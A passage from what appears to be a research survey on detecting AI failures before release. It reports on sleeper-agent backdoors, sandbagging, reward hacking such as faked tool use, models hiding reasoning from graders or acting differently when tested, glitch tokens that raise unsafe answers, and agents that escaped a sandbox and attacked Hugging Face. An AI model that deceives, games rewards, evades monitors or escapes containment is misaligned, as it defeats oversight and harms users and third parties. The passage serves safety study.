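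Anthropic checked whether almost any direction would have done as well. Most random directions scored poorly, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%. Probes based on unrelated factual questions, where one of the two answers was plainly false, scored up to 98.7%. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe did not distinguish between the dates.

These results suggest that training had made the difference between safe and dangerous prompts unusually prominent in the activations, so many probes could detect it. Anthropic warned that this prominence may be a side effect of planting the behaviour. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a later paper, likewise suggests that sleeper agents may be too simple a test. The false alarms in the sandbagging game support this caution, because the red team in that game had a reason to make the probes fail.

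Even a probe this accurate would raise too many false alarms at deployment scale, because on average 0.7% of safe prompts score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen dangerous one. The probe also reacts only when the trigger is present, so testing the model on prompts from 2023 would not reveal how the model behaves in 2024.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

The results of auditing games apply to real models only if planted faults resemble natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a model on many examples about one subject. But real training covers many subjects, and a fault may arise from a small part of it.

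In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text before and after narrow fine-tuning. They averaged the change in activations across the texts at each of the first five tokens. This average change could reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When they added the change to the activations of a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the model began to write about cakes in answer to unrelated requests.

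They gave this information to an agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models, using at most five exchanges with each. In 82% of cases it could name the subject without questioning the model. Without the information, the best agent identified the subject for only 39% of the models, even with 50 exchanges.

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring text about cakes. They tested this by removing the change in activations. The models then did worse on their fine-tuning data, as expected, and two of the three did better on ordinary text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

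A tool may succeed in an auditing game by detecting fine-tuning on a single subject. It could then fail on a fault that nobody planted, even one as harmful and common as the planted one.

One remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data that plants the behaviour. When Minder and colleagues did this, even one part in ten noticeably weakened the traces, and with equal parts the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the mixed data also instilled the planted facts less strongly, so researchers may have to choose between a realistic model and one that clearly has the planted behaviour.

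There is also no standard method for making a test model realistic. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares training methods and finds that which one produces the models that are easiest to interpret depends on the behaviour, the interpretability tool and the type of network. Only one method, which the paper calls "integrated", made models harder to interpret fairly often. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how natural a test model's activations and written reasoning look, and training it to meet several such criteria at once. This would let researchers reject the most artificial models, but a natural-looking model could still differ from one whose fault arose by accident.

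A planted fault can also be harder to find than a natural one. The red team in the sandbagging game deliberately trained its models to defeat the auditors, and Taylor and colleagues point out that accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect. A model that developed a rare fault by accident may not have learned to hide it. Success rates from auditing games could therefore be higher or lower than they would be for natural faults, depending on whether the traces of fine-tuning help auditors more than the training in concealment hinders them.

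The most direct reply to the objection is to test tools on faults that nobody planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* includes such a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot. An earlier large search had found prompts that triggered these claims, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The researchers trained the model on examples of each behaviour, adjusting 5% of the parameters that full training adjusts. The false claims about code reached 64% of the level that full training produced, while the other two behaviours reached 0%.

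The method distinguished the natural fault from the two controls without using any of the prompts that trigger it. It also worked on seven of the *AuditBench* models with examples that were only related to the planted behaviour, so an auditor's guess doesn't have to be exact. But the researchers already knew about the false claims about code when they ran the test.

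## Failures explained afterwards and then screened for

Researchers discovered two failures by accident, explained them, and used the explanations to test other models. In one, odd strings of text made language models give bizarre answers. In the other, training on a narrow set of bad examples made models behave badly on unrelated subjects. Nobody had planted either failure to test auditors. The explanation of the odd strings has held for almost every model researchers have checked, but the explanation of the broad misbehaviour has held less reliably.

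### Strings that break a model

In early 2023, Cooper and Watkins's *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* described a set of tokens, now called glitch tokens, that caused a previously unknown kind of failure in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The resulting answers included insults. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3's answers vary from run to run, even at temperature zero.

The cause lies in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build it separately, from a smaller collection of text than they use to train the model. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's text can therefore get its own token even if it hardly ever occurs in the model's training text, in which case the model learns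 almost nothing about that token.

A single document can be enough to create such tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, to one document that showed how long a variable name can be in Java. In GPT-2, many of the neglected tokens are full or partial usernames.

These failures occur on rare inputs. The model may fail nearly every time a particular string appears, but few users ever type it, though they can do so innocently. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", which a model took to be a game about building forts. When a space was added after "fort", the model correctly described a library of icons.

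### Finding the tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo worked out what a neglected token should look like inside a model. For each token, a model has an input vector, the list of numbers it looks up when the token appears in the text, and an output vector, which it uses to calculate the token's logit. Some models use the same table of vectors for both, and others keep two tables.

In a model with two tables, training adjusts an input vector only when its token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If a token never appears, nothing counteracts the shrinking, and its input vector ends up close to zero. Without weight decay, the vector stays at its starting value, which is typically small. Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by the length of their input vectors and treat those with the shortest vectors as suspect.

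This doesn't work with a shared table, because training adjusts every output vector at every step. It raises the logit of the correct next token and lowers the others. A token that is never correct only ever gets pushed down, so all such tokens drift in roughly the same direction. To find that direction, Land and Bartolo take some tokens that they know are unused, such as placeholders, and average their output vectors to get a reference vector u. For each token i with output vector E_i, they then calculate the cosine distance

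C_i = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The tokens with the smallest distances are suspect.

Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% of tokens by running the model on repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They count a suspect as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. They leave out tokens that stand for part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer can never produce.

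Land and Bartolo could check the ranking on OLMo, an open model, because its developers could supply the number of times each token occurred in training. The vectors closely tracked these counts, from tokens that never occurred up to the most common. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, they confirmed 191. Testing only the top 2% of the ranking, or 993 tokens, had already found 175 of these, about 92%.

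| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Suspects tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

These differences support the explanation. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same text, has very few glitch tokens. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, has three times as many as GPT-2 XL. In Qwen1.5, 83% of the suspects failed, so there are probably many more glitch tokens below the 2% cut-off.

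Outsiders can test a closed model by trying strings that fail in open models with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo did this with OpenAI's models and found that all those older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the strings. The cause of glitch tokens had been public for more than a year when GPT-4o was released, but its new tokenizer still brought a new set of them, some apparently from Chinese advertisements.

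### Glitch tokens in current models

Tang and colleagues asked each of ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in its vocabulary. The models failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of their tokens. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest Qwen model in the test, failed to repeat 16,884 of its 248,320 tokens, or 6.8%.

Land and Bartolo had typically confirmed failures in between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. Tang and colleagues found 11,733 repetition failures in Llama 3.1 8B, about 21 times the number that Land and Bartolo confirmed for the closely related Llama 3 8B. Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies define a failure, so it doesn't mean that the problem has grown. Tang and colleagues count a token as a failure if the model makes a single mistake in repeating it, and they include the partial characters that the earlier test left out.

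The researchers also tested the explanation causally. For each failing token, they looked for other tokens that spell the same text and substituted them before the text reached the model. This fixed 85.1% of the failing tokens on average. Since the characters were the same, those failures must have come from how the tokenizer had grouped them.

Glitch tokens can cause more serious problems than a misunderstood name. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the unrepaired models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests, compared with 6.1% with the substitutions in place. They also cite forum posts and a bug report about similar problems in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. New models evidently still have glitch tokens, even though the cause is known and they are easy to test for.

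### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident and reported it in 2025. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers looked for the cause. They first showed that the effect isn't limited to code, since training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance also produced it. When asked for ways to make money quickly after training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

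To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and steered the model with each of the top 1,000. A feature counted as a cause if strengthening it made the original model misbehave and suppressing it made the retrained model behave better, and ten features stood out on this test.

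The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of characters, including bad ones. Training on the new data then strengthens a bad character, because this makes the wrong advice in that data more probable, and the same character also affects answers on other subjects.

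Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a simpler method to find a direction. They compared a model's activations when a system prompt told it to be evil with those when a prompt told it to be kind, and called the difference a persona vector. They reported that narrow training shifts a model broadly along such vectors. The method needs no sparse autoencoder, but researchers have to name a trait before looking for it.

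### How early the warning came

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones. However, they had used some of the same models to rank the features, which makes the result less impressive.

A better test came from mixing good and bad training data. Models trained on health advice began to misbehave in the tests once 25% of the data was bad, and models trained on code did so at 75%. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

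A developer could use that as a warning about the data. But it isn't clear whether the models trained on 5% bad data had a rare failure that the 44 questions missed, or no failure at all. A rare failure is plausible, because Goodfire's much smaller model, trained on the same share of bad medical advice, gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. Nobody has checked whether the feature's activity predicts such low failure rates.

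The feature was also more active in a model that the researchers had trained to cheat on programming problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In this case, the feature's higher activity was a sign of a real problem that the main test had missed.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it without much sampling, and had questions that brought it out. When they ranked the features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor who read descriptions of all 100 might have become suspicious, but the researchers don't know how well the causal tests would work without a known misbehaviour to measure.

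### Predictions on new data and other models

Later work has reproduced much of this on open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of directions throughout the bad training prevented broad misalignment entirely. When the researchers removed the same number of random directions, the misalignment rate was 27.5%.

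It would be even more useful to know how a dataset will affect a model before training on it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions would draw the most harmful answers. They tested 12 combinations of six models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and four harmful datasets. For each of 822 real user prompts, they measured how far the prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the prompts in the training data. They then trained the model and had a language model score how harmful its answers were.

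*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that ordering the prompts from nearest to farthest also ordered their answers from most to least harmful. Before the training, the correlation was only −0.07. The effect differed from question to question.

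The figure of −0.73 overstates how well the method would do on a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each combination. More fundamentally, the method uses only the questions in the training data, so replacing every bad answer with a good one would leave the distances unchanged, even though Wang and colleagues found that training on good advice causes no misalignment. A developer can therefore use the method to decide where to look for harm from a bad dataset, but not to find out whether the dataset is bad.

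Li and colleagues also tested whether one internal direction accounts for emergent misalignment in general. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The directions from models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with an average similarity of −0.04.

| What the researchers removed from the model trained on bad medical advice | Misaligned answers |
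|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% |
| The direction found in that same model | 1.3% |
| The direction found in the model trained on insecure code | 15.3% |

A developer who relied on the direction from insecure code would have made the medical model more than three times worse. Format seems to be part of the reason, because rewriting the same bad content in a different format, such as by turning medical advice into program code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

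Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. They note that a system prompt telling a model to be evil produces harmful answers with no consistent relation to distance from any training data. The steering experiments still show that persona features can cause misbehaviour. Different datasets may act on different mixtures of features, and Wang and colleagues found that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of both features and behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives some support for a common core, reporting that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) were in the same locations in every fine-tuned model.

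The distance measure can fail after even a small change in wording. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers changed a great deal, but distance hardly predicted the change. A direction they fitted to the harmfulness scores predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But those scores came from the misaligned model, so a developer could calculate this direction only after training.

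### Side effects of other kinds of training

Developers would rather have one tool that finds any side effect of training than a separate test for each. *Reviving Your Mneme* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a tool, called MNEME. It compares a model before and after fine-tuning by training a crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, so it doesn't need the fine-tuning data. It then measures which features fine-tuning strengthened or weakened, and a language model describes each one.

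Kassem and colleagues describe this as predicting side effects, but the tool needs a model that has already been fine-tuned. It can therefore help developers before deployment, but not when they are deciding whether to start the training.

One test used models from which the researchers had removed knowledge about weapons. This also damaged the models' performance in other subjects, and the tool had to identify those subjects. It found 96% of them for a Llama model with three billion parameters and 92% for one with eight billion, compared with 47% for random guessing. The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a tool that listed every subject would get 100%.

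To study emergent misalignment, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code. They used another language model to match the features with misbehaviour they already knew about. The tool found 68.2% of harmful behaviours according to the results section, but 50% according to the introduction.

For comparison, GPT-4o predicted the side effects from a description of the training, without examining the model. Its predictions covered only 27.9% of the harmful behaviours for emergent misalignment. For fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions, which can weaken a model's refusals, they covered 94.1%, slightly more than the tool's 92.9%. Comparing the internals was therefore worth the effort when the side effect was surprising, but it was no better than guessing when published work had already described the side effect.

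### Why one explanation carried over better

The explanation of glitch tokens gives a cause that developers can measure directly. If a token was nearly absent from training, they can tell from its vectors, whatever the token means and whoever built the model. The number of tokens is limited, so testers can check all of them, as Tang and colleagues did. The explanation nearly meets Hempel's requirement that an explanation could have served as a prediction. Anyone with GPT-2's weights could have found the short or misdirected vectors years before 2023, but nobody had a reason to look.

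With emergent misalignment, researchers can measure a feature becoming more active and show that it affects behaviour, but they can't yet work out from a new dataset which features will become more active or by how much. Their predictions work best for data that resembles their original examples. The number of possible datasets and questions is also unlimited, so researchers can't test them all as they can test every token in a vocabulary.

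Both explanations were much easier to find because the failures were easy to repeat. A researcher with a glitch token could trigger the fault at will, and a few dozen questions were enough to show emergent misalignment. Failures caused by rare samples would be much harder to study this way.

Each test also detects only failures caused by the mechanism it was designed for. Developers could run all of them on the coding assistant that inserts security holes when the date is 2032 or later and find nothing. The date consists of common tokens, so its vectors would look normal. The toxic persona feature might not activate on any file with an earlier date, and a comparison of features on general text might never include the trigger. Developers would have no pre-release test for this fault until somebody had traced one of the security holes to the date.

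## Replaying real conversations before release

Developers can also look for failures without a particular mechanism in mind, by giving an unreleased model people's conversations with its predecessor and seeing how it replies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI uses this method, which the paper calls deployment simulation, and reports tests of it on four of the company's releases.

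The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
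4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a grading prompt for each one, and have a language model grade the replies. If it flags 30 replies in 200,000, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Replaying real conversations shows how often a model fails and provides examples of the failures, but it doesn't explain what causes them. Statistically, it is naive sampling, except that the inputs come from real users rather than from testers' guesses about what users will ask.

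### What the researchers measured

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and roughly 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all "Thinking" versions that reason before they reply. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results apply to ordinary chat.

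They forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which cover nine of the harmful-content categories. The second assumed that each rate would stay the same as in the previous release.

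### Predicting the direction of change

Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate in one of those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all the tracked categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large. The 92% applies only to the nine categories, although The Decoder's news report *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives it alongside the figure of 20 categories.

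The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to extremism, which accounted for three of the baseline's six misses. The Challenging Prompts produced no failures in that category for any model, so the baseline predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the baseline in seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the baseline in 16.

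The forecast rates were usually close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some categories are always far more common than others.

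### No better than last time's rate

The harder test was whether the simulation could beat the assumption that nothing would change. For a forecast p and K flagged replies out of N, the researchers used the score

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where a lower score is better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so the result gives no support to the claim that the simulation is the better forecaster.

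| Category (rates per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

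Common behaviours largely determine this score. The simulation did well on lying about tools and poorly on fabricated facts, and the two effects almost exactly cancelled out. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Extremism hardly affected the total, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method forecasts the rarest categories.

Williams and colleagues point out that, in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than last time's rate did. But this comparison favors the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

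### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This behaviour misleads users about where an answer came from, but it is neither very rare nor severe.

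The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. A developer who trusted the prediction would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

To find out why forecasts missed, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. This splits each error into two factors:

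observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / replay on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay on GPT-5.4's conversations / replay on GPT-5.2's conversations)

The first factor measures how the simulated environment differs from the real product, since both involve the same kind of model and conversations. The second measures the effect of changes in what users say. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking.

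The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product. They say they have since fixed this, but they have not shown that the fix would have corrected this forecast. Before a release, a developer can check the environment by replaying the current model on its own conversations, although a flaw that doesn't affect the current model might still affect the new one.

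Changes in the conversations mattered less, but these were successive versions of one product, and a new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for. Even within one release, a typical category varied more from week to week than between neighbouring releases, though changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that. The researchers now think sampling only the most recent weeks would have been better.

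### When the evidence dates from

Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but they ran it afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour. The result shows that the replies contained detectable examples, though it is weaker evidence than a discovery by people who did not know about them. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations after release found no new kind of misbehaviour, so there was nothing for an earlier audit to catch. The researchers say the evidence that their audit is sensitive enough is limited, since it comes from one fairly common behaviour.

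The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results used to check the forecasts until the next day. They then found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One was the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The other had weakened the Challenging Prompts baseline.

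| Version of the forecasts | p-value against last time's rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Updated after release, results unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final forecasts beat the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation because they made corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either baseline. Hiding the results kept the team from adjusting the April forecasts to fit them, but it can't show that the March version was good enough for a release decision.

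### How rare a failure can be

The researchers also calculated how common a new behaviour must be for their audit to detect it reliably. They assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. A behaviour expected to appear 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In 700,000 conversations, 20 appearances is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000.

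That floor applies to the audit after release. On the same assumptions, a pre-release simulation of 200,000 conversations would have a floor of 10 per 100,000. For behaviours that already have a grader, OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at one in 200,000 messages. In a service used 100 million times a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day, and a new behaviour at 2.86 per 100,000 nearly 2,900 times.

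Finding rarer failures takes far more replays. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, and a 0.1% chance of containing one that happens once in a billion. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-billion failure would take about three billion replays, and a language model would have to grade each of them.

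Replaying more conversations won't reveal a failure if no current conversation contains its trigger. For example, the coding assistant that inserts security holes from 2032 onwards would pass a replay of every job users sent it in 2026.

Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations more often and then correcting the estimate for this, as in importance sampling. Replayed conversations could also supply the evaluation queries for extreme value forecasts. OpenAI has described a related tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating.

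### Whether the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. If the model behaves better as a result, a failure forecast based on the test will be too low. Suppressing features linked to this recognition made unethical behaviour more common in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers reported on a stage of training that o3, an earlier reasoning model, went through before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

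Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
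|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The model mostly recognised conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations lack these signs because they started as real ones. This is a strong reason to use them, particularly for models that might behave well only when observed.

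Two of the measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the earlier training stage and release, and its misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. Even if a replay seems real to the model, the forecast can be wrong if the software differs from the real product, which may have happened with calculator hacking.

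### Replaying the work of agents

An agent is harder to replay because its next action depends on what its tools return, and it may call them hundreds of times. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to prevent, so for about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave this model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

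The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 could not tell the two apart. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

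The original run helps the simulator less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, and a new kind of failure may well begin with such a departure. The method also replays only the latest turn of a conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts for chat. But a failure that builds up over many turns, or among many agents as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, may never arise when the replay starts from a conversation with an older model.

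The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI used these replays before a release. An automated monitor rated the severity of each run from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4, for example by acting when the user had only asked a question, but nearly all of the misbehavior was minor. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of runs, and neither reached level 4.

These figures reflect unfamiliar failures only to the extent that the monitor detects them. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated at level 3, the monitor gave at least a 3 in 97.6% of attempts. OpenAI then removed the description of each category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a category that nobody had thought of. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4,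 so they could miss a severe failure even if the simulation produced it.

### Public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons.

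Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on the public conversations, at a rate similar to its rate in real use. So replaying conversations can reveal a new model's own faults even when the conversations are years old. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the others. Most of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two messages from the user.

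They also replayed 10,000 of the conversations with 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models had also been tested with Petri, the automated agent that looks for severe misconduct in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about a model's tendency towards severe misconduct, or that Petri's average scores may mostly reflect common faults, but they don't know which explanation is right. If it is the second, neither ranking would help much in judging the risk of rare, extreme failures.

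### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI continued to use the method after GPT-5.4, but published checks of its accuracy still come mainly from the four releases in the original study. In its documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies might break its harassment policy before other safeguards were applied. It called the process experimental and said the estimates sometimes had significant biases. It also suspected that removing personal details from conversations had led the graders to wrongly report facts as fabricated.

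OpenAI has not relied on these forecasts for every update. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update to ChatGPT, reports tests with challenging prompts and simulated users but no rates forecast from replayed conversations. In conversations with simulated users about self-harm, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. Online experiments showed no such increase in bad replies. Replaying ordinary conversations could help to investigate this kind of disagreement before any users receive the new model.

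OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra, released in September 2026, received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders read that reasoning, as graders did for misaligned behaviour in Williams and colleagues' study, the number of flags may have fallen partly because misbehaviour had become harder to detect.

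## Investigations after real incidents

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test escaped the environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published detailed investigations in August.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

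The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared internal server. On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task found that it could use this server to leave messages for agents in other runs. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI found that they had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

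Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about the agents' separate, later activity inside OpenAI's systems.

### What the investigators could see

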